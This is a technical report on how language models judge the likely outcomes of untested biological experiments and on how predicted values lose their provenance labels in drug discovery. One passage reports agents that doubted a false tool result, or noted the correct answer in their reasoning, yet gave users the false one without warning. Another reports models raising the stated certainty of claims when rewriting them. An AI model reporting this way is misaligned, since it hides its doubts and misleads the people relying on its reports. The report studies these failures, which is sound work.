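Drug developers often have to estimate how an untested experiment would turn out from the results of related ones. A model that does this has to judge how much each result bears on the untested experiment. In the most thorough test so far, from October 2026, two frontier models ranked biological hypotheses well above chance, but their probability estimates scored worse than answering 0.5 every time would have. Training a smaller model on a suitable score fixed much of the problem, though mainly for the kinds of experiment it had trained on.

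### Predicting a hidden result from related ones

Igoe and colleagues at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, built a benchmark, EDB-Bio, from published data. It has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes. For each episode, they hid one real experimental result and wrote down the hypothesis it tested. The model reads up to 16 other real results and states the probability that the hidden one supports the hypothesis.

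| Source of the data | Form of the hypothesis | When it counts as true |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M, which records how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells | Drug D raises (or lowers) the activity of gene G in cell line C | A statistically significant change of more than about 1.4-fold in the stated direction |
| DepMap, which uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable genes in cancer cells | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | A growth score of −0.5 or lower, where 0 means no effect and −1 is typical of an essential gene, and a probability of at least 0.5 that the need is real |
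| GWAS Catalog, which lists links between genetic variants and traits in people | Variant S raises (or lowers) trait T | A p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ and an effect in the stated direction |

In one episode, the model must judge whether encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence provided shows that the drug lowered the gene's activity by 28% in a line of lung cancer cells and raised it by 45% in a line of skin cancer cells. It also includes a result in which another drug had no clear effect in the stomach line, and three unrelated results. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but a careful biologist with the same evidence would probably have given the hypothesis a probability near 0.5.

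Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half are true in each of the three domains. In the raw data, only about 9% of the Tahoe measurements show a significant change, and 9.7% of the DepMap pairs of gene and cell line show that the cells need the gene. The GWAS Catalog has the opposite imbalance because it mostly lists associations that studies found. Without this balancing, a model could get a good Brier score on Tahoe and DepMap by giving every hypothesis a low probability. The standard prompt includes an explanation of the assay and the rule for counting a hypothesis as true, but not the fact that half the hypotheses are true.

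### Good ranking, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, both set to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 had 0.752, both well above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

The two models' Brier scores were 0.288 (95% interval 0.279 to 0.296) and 0.277 (0.269 to 0.285). Igoe and colleagues describe these as comparable to a constant prediction of 0.5, but that constant scores 0.25, which is below both intervals, so both models did worse.

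A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows how this can happen to a model that ranks well. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and calculates

Brier score ≈ θ̄(1 − θ̄) + Σ wₖ(p̄ₖ − θ̄ₖ)² − Σ wₖ(θ̄ₖ − θ̄)²

Here θ̄ is the share of all hypotheses that are true, wₖ is the share of predictions in bin k, p̄ₖ is their average stated probability, and θ̄ₖ is the share of them that proved true. The first term is the score for always stating the overall rate, which is 0.25 here. The middle term is the penalty for poor calibration. The last term, called resolution, is the credit for separating likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives

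0.25 + 0.083 − 0.043 = 0.290

which differs slightly from the measured 0.288 because of the binning. Its calibration errors cost it almost twice what it gained by telling the hypotheses apart.

The models' stated probabilities were mostly too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. The term can mislead, because a probability of 0.10 is a fairly confident prediction that the experiment will fail to support the hypothesis. A team using such a model that dropped every hypothesis rated below 0.2 would drop many that an experiment would have supported.

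### Could the low probabilities be reasonable?

Most claims that a particular drug changes the activity of a particular gene are false, but the test had a balanced mix of true and false claims, and the standard prompt didn't tell the models this. A model that started from realistic rates would look too pessimistic on the test even if it weighed every result perfectly.

A model's assumption about how many hypotheses are true can greatly change its answer. Suppose a model assumes that 9% of such hypotheses are true and, after reading the evidence, gives this one a 20% probability. Its odds, p / (1 − p), rose from about 0.1 to 0.25, so the evidence multiplied them by about 2.5. If half of such hypotheses are true, the odds should start at 1, and the same evidence should raise them to about 2.5, a probability of about 72%.

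The scores for each domain fit this explanation. Both models did worst on the drug data, where true hypotheses are naturally rare, with Brier scores of about 0.34. They did best on the genetic data, where the catalogue consists mostly of real associations. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 there, its only score better than the constant.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the models' assumed base rate explained the error by telling them to start from a probability of 0.5. If a wrong base rate had been the only problem, this should have corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking. Calibration improved only modestly, and the ranking got worse. The assumed base rate therefore seems to explain at most part of the error, unless the models followed the instruction poorly. Either way, a company can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to fix the problem.

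A statistical correction worked much better. For each domain, the researchers took cases with known outcomes and fitted two numbers, a and b, in

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

When applied to other cases, the correction cut the Brier score of GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206 and that of Claude Opus 5 to 0.200, with almost no change in ranking. The models' answers evidently contained useful information on the wrong scale. But the correction needs a record of past predictions and outcomes for the same kind of experiment, which a new assay doesn't have.

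The objection limits what the benchmark shows about real projects. In a screen where 9% of hypotheses are true, the models' low probabilities might be closer to the truth than they were on the benchmark. Igoe and colleagues didn't test the models on the natural mix of true and false hypotheses.

### How far should one result move a belief?

A model can also go wrong in how much it changes its mind, and this error can be measured separately from its starting point. The *weight of evidence* of a result is the change it makes to the log-odds:

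w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. For an ideal reasoner, it is how many times more probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The factor of 10 gives the answer in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced for evidence that arrives piece by piece.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that the invented compound 17 blocks the drug-resistant mutant of kinase K. After reading that the related compound 9 blocks the mutant, it raises the probability to 0.60. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.5, so the Bayes factor is 3.5 and the weight of evidence is 5.4 decibans.

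An evaluator needs many such updates to find out whether 5.4 decibans was too much. If the model's updates turn out to be twice as large as they should be on the log scale, the result justified an update of only 2.7 decibans, a Bayes factor of about 1.9. The odds should then have risen to about 0.8, and the probability to about 0.45. Compound 17's chance of passing the mutant assay would be close to even, whereas the model's answer suggested that it would probably pass.

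Igoe and colleagues grouped each model's updates by size. Among cases where the model had started from a similar belief, they compared how often hypotheses proved true after large updates and after updates near zero. They summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Every model they tested overreacted, with a slope below 1. The lowest slope was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning. Its updates were on average about eight times too large, so when it moved from 0.30 to 0.60, the evidence would have justified a move to only about 0.34. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

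Some of this overreaction is noise. A language model may give slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing twice, and the calculation treats that variation as an unjustified update. But one of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained always gives the same answer to the same input, and its slope was still only 0.41.

Large reactions to single results led to little learning overall. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the right answer on average, the least of any model. On the CRISPR data, neither frontier model reliably gave the right answer a higher probability after reading the evidence, although both ranked those hypotheses well, with AUROCs of about 0.80. Much of that ranking therefore seems to come from prior knowledge of the genes and cell lines, which would be more limited for a new compound. The research agents that gathered results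 but did not use them showed a similar pattern.

Poor arithmetic is probably not the main reason models misjudge what evidence supports. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well models update their beliefs in ProteinWorld, a setting with invented protein classes and experiments. Known formulas link the results to the classes, so software can calculate the correct belief after each experiment. Models generally broke the rules of probability when they answered directly. With reasoning, they could calculate the correct beliefs exactly and stay consistent over more than ten results. When the formulas had no exact solution, models that could both reason and run code came close.

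No formula determines how much weight to give a result in lung cancer cells when the question is about stomach cancer cells. Code can combine such weights correctly, but someone has to choose them first, and models seem to do this badly. In EDB-Bio, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reasoned at length and still overreacted to the evidence.

### The order and relevance of the evidence

The order of the results should not affect the final probability. Igoe and colleagues tested this by placing the same strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten, leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect. Claude Opus 5 gave the result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, which shifts a probability near 50% by less than two percentage points. For the frontier models, order is therefore a minor problem compared with calibration. Qwen3 without reasoning gave the result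 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first.

They also paired a supporting result with an invented copy that showed the opposite. The weight a model gives the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gives each result separately. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54.

The models often disagreed with experts about which results matter. For the drug data, bioinformaticians ranked results for the same drug in other cells as the most relevant evidence. They ranked drugs with the same mechanism second, then other drugs in the same cells, then a summary of the drug's overall effect on those cells, and unrelated results last. All the models gave drugs with the same mechanism less weight than this order implies. The models that had not been trained on EDB-Bio gave the summaries too much weight, Claude Opus 5 most of all.

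The experts may be wrong about the drugs with the same mechanism. In one episode, the benchmark labels artesunate, a malaria drug, as sharing a mechanism with belumosudil, which treats a complication of transplants. They match only because the dataset lists both as "inhibitor/antagonist", but they act on different proteins. A trained model was probably right to question the label and set the result aside. Igoe and colleagues accept that some disagreements may come from flaws in the ranking.

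The trained models provide a rough check on the experts' ranking because they learned from the outcomes of real experiments. Training brought the weight they gave the summaries into line with that ranking, which suggests that the other models do overrate the summaries. It didn't do the same for drugs with a shared mechanism, so the experts may have ranked those too high.

### Training on the probability itself

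A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If a hypothesis has a probability q of being true and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't change the first term on the right-hand side, and the second term is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, a model that states 0.9 adds 0.04 to its expected penalty.

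Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way and called them Ibis0. Two write a probability, one immediately and the other after reasoning, and their training reward was 1 minus the squared error. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and was trained with a different proper scoring rule. The table gives the scores before and after the two-number correction.

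| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Training improved both ranking and calibration, and a fairly small model outperformed the frontier models. But the correction greatly narrows the gap, and with it Claude Opus 5 does slightly better than Ibis0 with reasoning. A company with enough past outcomes to train a model might therefore first try using them to correct an existing one.

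The classifier has the best overall score, but it is the wrong choice for judging how much a single result should count. Its slope for updates is 0.41, while Ibis0 without reasoning has a slope of 0.89, the only one that might truly be 1. The classifier was also the model most affected by which result came first.

For 53% of the genetic test episodes, the hidden result had appeared as evidence somewhere in the training data, which could have inflated these scores. But removing all of these episodes changed the trained models' average scores by at most 0.006.

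The more serious limit is that the classifier's gains only partly carried over to unfamiliar data. When Igoe and colleagues trained it on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. The model had learned how high its probabilities should be, but was hardly any better at identifying which hypotheses in the new domain were more likely to be true. Its Brier scores were 0.254 for the drug data, 0.234 for the CRISPR data and 0.299 for the genetic data, so it beat a constant prediction of 0.5 only on the CRISPR data.

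Even the calibration may carry over less well outside the benchmark. Half the hypotheses in each of the three domains are true by design, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the calibration transferred. A model that has learned to centre its answers on 0.5 would be far too optimistic in a project where one hypothesis in ten is true.

Ibis0 was also used to choose which experiment to look at next. Software picked the experiment it estimated would most reduce the model's uncertainty. The first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information, about 2.5 times as much as the best frontier model's choice. However, the classifier both supplied the probabilities behind the choices and measured the information gained, which favours its own picks. The method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when scored by the probability given to the correct answer. When simply asked to pick an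 experiment, Ibis0 did no better than the other models.

### Experiments without their results

A company's files contain many study plans and protocols, some with results and some without. A description of an experiment covers what someone measured or plans to measure, so on its own it supports no conclusion about the outcome. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) tested in April 2026 whether models distinguish a description of an experiment from evidence of its outcome.

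The study used feasible and infeasible claims linked to published materials science papers. A language model extracted short descriptions of each paper's experiments and, separately, of its outcomes. Five models then judged whether each claim was feasible, given either the claim alone or the claim with the descriptions of the experiments, the outcomes, or both. In some runs, the models received only a random half of the descriptions.

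| Model | Claim only | Half of the experiments | All experiments | All outcomes | Both in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

For every model except GPT-5.1, adding descriptions of the experiments lowered accuracy, and adding only half of the descriptions lowered it more than adding all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 67% to 48%, though it could have stayed at 67% by ignoring the descriptions.

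Results on a second set of claims suggest why. The literature supports every claim in this set, so a model that always answers "feasible" gets everything right. The same four models did better on this set when they saw the experiments, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79% to 98%. GPT-5.1 didn't change. The most likely explanation is that reading about a relevant experiment made the four models accept claims more readily, whether or not the claims were true. In the compound 17 example, a protocol for the mutant assay could make a model more confident that the compound works on the mutant before anyone has run the assay.

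Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that outcomes tend to improve accuracy beyond what the models already know, but their results on the materials claims hardly support this. When the models were given all the outcomes, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points for three of them and fell by 1 or 2 for the other two, while repeated runs varied by 3 to 5 points. A correlation measure in the study fell slightly for all five. It is odd that results from the paper behind a claim helped so little. The extracted summaries may have left out details needed to judge the claims, since all five models ended up between 64% and 66%.

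These models are older, and none of the materials claims is about biology. The GPT-5.1 finding suggests that newer models may handle bare protocols better, but a result from one model is weak evidence.

### GPT-5 and the genetics of drug targets

A more favourable result comes from a task closer to a real business decision. A drug is more likely to succeed if human genetics links its target to the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a target and an indication (the disease a drug is meant to treat) against databases of genetic associations. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to a trait sufficiently similar to the indication. Supported pairs made up 7.3% of the total and were about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others.

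Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TigerAI*, had GPT-5 produce this kind of genetic evidence for 13,022 target–indication pairs and compared it with an exhaustive study by human experts. They found that GPT-5's evidence was at least as informative about clinical success as the experts' and covered many more pairs.

This probably measures something different from the Brier score, so it doesn't contradict the poor scores on EDB-Bio. Evaluators usually judge such evidence by relative success. *ct-validation* (2026), a software framework for these comparisons, calculates it for each phase of clinical trials. If 20% of supported pairs reach approval and 8% of the others do, the relative success is 2.5. A high ratio shows that the evidence separates good pairs from bad ones, much as a high AUROC does, but it doesn't show that a stated probability is reliable. Frontier models could already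 rank hypotheses on EDB-Bio despite their poor Brier scores.

The comparison might also reflect trial outcomes in GPT-5's training text, which presumably included news of many approvals and failures. If that text reported that a drug against some target was approved for a disease, GPT-5 may describe the genetic evidence linking the two as strong because of the approval. The evidence would then seem to predict a success that was already in the training data. Database matching like that used by Minikel and colleagues avoids this problem because the matching rule doesn't use trial outcomes.

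Evidence from other models suggests that memory may matter less than feared. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models which targets would enter a first clinical trial for a disease in a given year, in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* Without any documents, the models had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.77 for years both before and after their training data ended. Any drop after the cutoff was at most 0.035, so the models were mostly judging plausibility. But they did no better than a simple count of each target's earlier trials in the same area of medicine, which had an AUROC of 0.754.

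Models improved much more when they could look up the answer. When Siu and colleagues gave them evidence from the newest version of a biomedical database, the best AUROC rose to 0.94. For most of the correct pairs, that evidence included a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. Evidence dated before the decision helped little, and it gave no model a significant gain on decisions made after the end of training.

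These results only partly answer the question about GPT-5. The six models have at most 70 billion parameters, and a frontier model may have memorized more. In addition, Siu and colleagues predicted whether a trial would start, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at whether drugs succeeded. Approvals and prominent failures get far more coverage than the registration of a first trial, so a model is more likely to have learned about them.

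Telling GPT-5 to ignore what it knows about trial outcomes would probably not rule out recall. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that such instructions fail because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after a cutoff. A better test would use only pairs whose trials reported after GPT-5's training data ended, and block access to later documents. If GPT-5's evidence still separated successes from failures as well as the experts' did, recall could not explain the result. Until someone reports such a test, a company choosing a target should treat GPT-5's genetic evidence as a list of leads and look up the study behind each one.

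## What happens when a predicted value is passed on as if it were data?

Language models often use a specialist program to predict something, such as a protein's structure or a compound's toxicity, and then write about the output. Many of these programs also estimate how reliable each prediction is, but that estimate covers less than people tend to assume, and it can be lost before anyone acts on the prediction.

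### How a prediction loses its label

*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a typical cycle. An agent gathers evidence and forms a hypothesis, a computation tool turns the hypothesis into predictions, and other tools test the predictions in experiments. A memory tool then stores what the agent learned, so predictions and measurements can end up in the same memory.

In the invented example, a prediction program produced compound 17's IC50 of 90 nM against the mutant kinase. Suppose the program also returned an error estimate, but an agent copied only the 90 into a table, under the heading "IC50 (nM)" and next to the measured 40. If a colleague later trains a new prediction model on the table, the model will learn the 90 as if it were a measured result. When the old program and the new model then agree about a similar compound, their agreement will look like independent confirmation,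 even though the new model was trained on the old program's prediction.

Using predictions as inputs to another model can be sensible if the developers know that the inputs are predictions. In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022) described each compound partly by the outputs of 373 other toxicity models, because earlier work had found that this improved predictions. But someone who sees only the final toxicity prediction can't tell that it depends on hundreds of others.

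*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "confidence laundering" as one component passing on an uncertain decision in a form that makes it look settled. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It may give its first choice a probability of 0.95 or 0.36, but the search tool receives the same query either way. This is mainly a position paper, and its small experiments don't involve drug development.

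Sometimes a predicted value is labeled as a prediction only in a caption. *From Benchmark to Bench*, a 2026 study of drug-discovery agents, includes figures that show the best measured compound from a GSK or Sanofi project beside the top proposals from a language model and a molecule generator. A model predicted the proposals' values, while the measured compound's value came from an experiment. A careful reader will learn this from the caption, but software that extracts only the structures and numbers will lose the distinction.

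Labels written as prose also weaken when models rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, several of them small, rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of the outputs, depending on the model and task, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A language model judged these changes. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

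In Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed an invented news article through chains of 100 steps. Hedges disappeared within about one step, while the claims they qualified often remained. The article contained only two hedges, so this is weak evidence of how often claims lose their hedges elsewhere.

Models seem more likely to preserve a claim's uncertain status when it is written in a labelled field than in a bracketed remark. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 synthetic claims both ways and had models compress them along with other notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the status 30% of the time with a field and 14% with a remark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56% of the time with a field and 41% with a remark. The compression was severe, with eight notes reduced to 12 words, but the models often lost the status even when it was in a field.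 A company would do better to keep the status in a machine-readable record that no model rewrites.

### Do agents pass on a tool's uncertainty?

A direct test would give an agent a scientific prediction with a stated uncertainty and check whether that uncertainty appeared in the agent's final report. A few literature searches found no such test, though one may exist.

The closest study is *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), which gave 14 models false results from three tools (web search, another language model and a program that runs code). On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, or wrote down the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one. They rarely warned the user about the conflict. Agents that leave out their own doubts may well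 also leave out an error estimate that a tool returns.

*When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a tool closer to a toxicity predictor. The tool was a neural network that had learned to classify items from their links to other items. Agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger language models did so more completely, even where they could have found a better answer without it. The tests used general benchmarks, not chemistry.

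The effect on confidence depends on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search increased agents' overconfidence and running code reduced it, probably because code gives definite feedback and search results are noisy. A property predictor returns a single number, like a calculation, but the number may be wrong, like a search result. These results don't show whether a predictor would raise or lower an agent's confidence.

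### What a structure's confidence scores cover

AlphaFold and similar programs predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Their output gives the position of each atom, as a crystal structure does, along with several confidence scores.

| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| pLDDT, from 0 to 100 for each amino acid or atom | How well the distances to nearby atoms would match an experimental structure. Above 90 is very high and below 50 is very low. |
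| PAE, in ångströms for each pair of amino acids | How far out of place one amino acid would be after aligning the predicted and true structures on the other. Lower is better. |
| ipTM, from 0 to 1 for a complex | How accurately the program has placed the molecules relative to each other. |

A program may predict each half of a protein well but position the halves relative to each other with low confidence. The pLDDT would then be high throughout, and only the PAE would show the uncertainty. In *Label-free SERS Discrimination of Native Proline Hydroxylation at Single-molecule peptide* (2026), the pLDDT was above 70 for three short protein fragments, and above 90 for one of them, but the PAE suggested moderate uncertainty about the relative positions of their parts. The researchers therefore treated the predictions as plausible local shapes, not definitive structures.

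The confidence scores are predictions too, so they can be wrong. *CONFIDE* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives a high pLDDT to structures that differ substantially from the experimental ones.

A drug team also often needs to know things that the scores don't estimate. For compound 17, the team needs to know how the resistance mutation changes the shape of kinase K. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 was no better at predicting such changes when its pLDDT was high. Keeping only structures with a pLDDT of at least 90 didn't help.

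The scores are also poor measures of how tightly two molecules bind. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025), the average correlation between measured binding strength and ipTM was −0.02 for AlphaFold 3, 0.13 for Boltz-2 and 0.07 for ESMFold2. But *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies*, a 2026 study of 4,184 candidates, found that for many targets, AlphaFold 3's confidence outputs helped to separate antibodies that bind from those that don't. These findings are compatible, because a score can help to find binders without showing which of them binds most tightly. A team could use the scores to choose which antibodies to test, but reporting them as binding strengths would be misleading.

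Structure databases label computed models. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of experimental structures, stopped accepting purely computed models in 2006. The website of its US branch also displays computed models, but marks them with a separate icon and identifiers that begin with AF or MA, and users can exclude them from searches.

The label is easier to miss in a downloaded file. In the older PDB file format, AlphaFold puts the pLDDT in the column that a crystal structure uses for the B-factor, a measure of how spread out an atom's position is. A high number in that column therefore indicates confidence in an AlphaFold file but usually uncertainty in a crystal structure file. If someone renames the AlphaFold file "kinase_K.pdb" and loads it into a docking program, which fits compounds into a protein, the program will typically return the same kind of score as it would for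 a crystal structure.

### Error bars for molecular properties

A program that predicts potency learns from compounds with measured potencies. Its *applicability domain* is the range of compounds or conditions for which tests have shown that it works. Software often judges whether a new compound falls within this domain by how closely it resembles the training compounds. *Beyond Heuristics* points out that resemblance doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction, because a small structural change can sharply alter potency. A program may also predict well for a compound unlike those it was trained on, if it has learned the relevant chemistry.

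Knowing that a compound is within the domain doesn't tell a team how large the error might be. *Conformal prediction* addresses this by adding an error range to any prediction program. The developer sets aside n compounds with measured values, called the calibration set, and sorts the program's errors on them by size. To cover a share 1 − α of new compounds, the developer uses the error at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

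where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 compounds and 90% coverage, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.8 log units. Potency on this scale is the pIC50, the negative base-10 logarithm of the IC50 in moles per litre, so a higher number means a more potent compound. A predicted pIC50 of 6.5 becomes a range of 5.7 to 7.3, or roughly 2 µM to 50 nM. The ends of the range differ 40-fold.

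This works if the new compound is like a random draw from the same source as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even if the program predicts badly, but the range will be wider.

With the same margin, the predicted 90 nM for compound 17 against the mutant becomes a range of about 14 to 560 nM. At 14 nM, the compound would be more potent against the mutant than against the normal enzyme, where its measured value was 40 nM. At 560 nM, it would be 14 times less potent against the mutant than against the normal enzyme. The team might make different decisions at the two ends of the range, but the range is missing from a table that shows only "90".

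### Why the guarantee fails for unfamiliar chemistry

The 90% guarantee holds only if new compounds resemble the calibration set, but drug discovery often involves making compounds unlike earlier ones. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured the effect of this difference with a program that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in fat compared with water. Each test molecule had a scaffold, or core ring structure, found nowhere else in the dataset.

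When the program was calibrated on molecules with familiar scaffolds, its 90% ranges contained the measured value only 84.1% of the time. Calibrating it on other molecules with new scaffolds raised coverage to 90.4% and made the ranges about 15% wider, but this requires measurements on the new chemistry, which a team may not have yet. In a second test, on whether compounds enter the brain, coverage stayed above 90%, so the shortfall doesn't always occur.

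A wide range doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar molecules either. In the first test, the width depended more on how much the measured values of similar training molecules varied than on how unfamiliar the molecule was. When Srivastava and Kassetty picked the molecules with the highest predicted values, 61.5% of their picks were hits. When they first discarded the 20% of molecules with the widest ranges, 59.1% were hits.

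The losses can be much larger. Morger and colleagues trained programs on 12 public datasets related to toxicity, including one for hERG, the heart channel in the compound 17 example. The programs labeled each compound active or inactive, or returned both labels when neither could be ruled out. Their answers should have included the correct label 80% of the time. They did so for 81% of compounds from the same period as the training data, but only 56% of compounds published years later. Recalibrating on more recent data raised this to between 73% and 77%, but the programs then returned a single label less often.

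When Morger and colleagues applied a program trained on public data to the chemical company BASF's own compounds, it labelled almost all of them inactive and included the correct label for essentially none of the compounds that damaged chromosomes. Someone who read only "predicted inactive, 80% confidence" would have had no warning of this.

Coverage is easier to restore when the mix of high and low values has changed but compounds with a given value still look much the same. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) assumes this kind of change and restores coverage by reweighting the calibration compounds, without retraining the program. Entirely new chemistry would often violate that assumption.

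### Signalling networks written by language models

Language models can also generate the prediction tool itself. Cells respond to hormones, drugs and stretching through chains of proteins that activate or inhibit one another. Biologists draw these chains as networks, and software can simulate what happens when a drug blocks one protein.

Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, gave GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the lists of genes from three networks that experts had built from the literature, and asked the models to supply the connections. The researchers then simulated the resulting networks and compared the predictions with published experiments that perturbed the cells.

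| Network | Expert connections recovered by the models | Experiments predicted by the models' networks | Experiments predicted by the experts' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of heart muscle cells | 38% to 64% | 6% to 33% of 114 | 95% |
| Activation of fibroblasts, which produce scar tissue | 24% to 60% | 17% to 22% of 83 | 82% |
| Response to stretching | 29% to 65% | 6% to 15% of 171 | 77% |

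The models recovered well-known early steps, such as a growth factor binding to its receptor, more reliably than the later steps that control genes in a particular type of cell. This may explain why the simulations did so much worse than the lists of connections. If a signal must pass through five connections and a model has a 60% chance of recovering each one, it recovers the whole path only 8% of the time.

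The main comparison used only those connections that also appear in the experts' networks, so the models got no credit for correct additions. Restoring the extra connections helped substantially with the fibroblast network but hardly at all with the other two. The prompts also required at least one connection for every gene, which could encourage guessing. An agent that searched the literature might do better. Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman's *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* (2025), an earlier version of the study with older models, found accuracies of 5% to 26%, so newer models had improved only a little.

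The models did better on the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, recovering 64% to 91% of the reactions. But most of the resulting networks either had no workable solution or predicted that the bacterium couldn't grow on any of the nutrients tested. None of this is strong evidence about "virtual cells", which are much broader simulations that often learn from large sets of cell measurements.

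The format of the networks also omitted the source of each connection. Each connection had only three fields: the protein that acts, the protein it acts on, and whether the effect is stimulation or inhibition. Without a field for a citation or confidence level, a connection supported by decades of experiments looked the same as a guess. If someone added such a network to a company's pathway database, a later user could easily mistake a guessed connection for an established one.

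### When a prediction deserves more trust than an assay

A predicted value can be closer to the truth than a measured one. Landrum and Riniker found that 27% of pairs of published IC50 values disagreed by tenfold or more. If the differences on the log scale follow a bell curve, each value has a typical error of about 0.64 log units. By the same assumption, the invented program with a 90% range of ±0.8 has a typical error of about 0.49, so its prediction would be the better estimate of the compound's potency. Among pairs with matching assay conditions, 13% disagreed that much, which implies a typical error of about 0.47, roughly equal to the program's.

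A well-validated prediction can deserve more trust than a single noisy assay, and regulators accept some computer predictions of mutagenicity under the ICH M7 guideline. But a prediction deserves that trust only for compounds that resemble the ones used to validate the model. A team can also reduce the noise in an assay by repeating it and averaging the results.

Predictions become less trustworthy when a team uses them to pick compounds. Among thousands of candidates, those with the best predicted values will include many whose prediction errors happened to be favourable. Molecule generators make this worse because they can exploit flaws in the docking scores they optimise, as van den Broek and colleagues warn. *From Benchmark to Bench* ranked its proposals by predicted value, so its figures probably make them look better than they are relative to the measured compounds. Srivastava and Kassetty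 tested a selection method designed to keep false hits to 20%. When they calibrated it on familiar scaffolds and applied it to new ones, the rate was 30%.

If a team has both a prediction and a measurement, it can combine them, giving more weight to the one with the smaller error. If the prediction's error is 0.49 and the measurement's is 0.64, the prediction should get 63% of the weight, and the combined error would be about 0.39 if the two errors are independent. The team can only do this if the table shows which value was predicted, which was measured, and how large each error is.

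## How do provenance-preserving designs work, and what do they leave unsolved?

Provenance-preserving designs attach to every claim a record of where it came from, so a predicted value is still labeled as a prediction after people or software copy it into other files. This makes claims much easier to trace, but it doesn't guarantee that the cited source supports the claim. The most detailed of these designs is also still only a proposal.

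### Evidence codes and PROV

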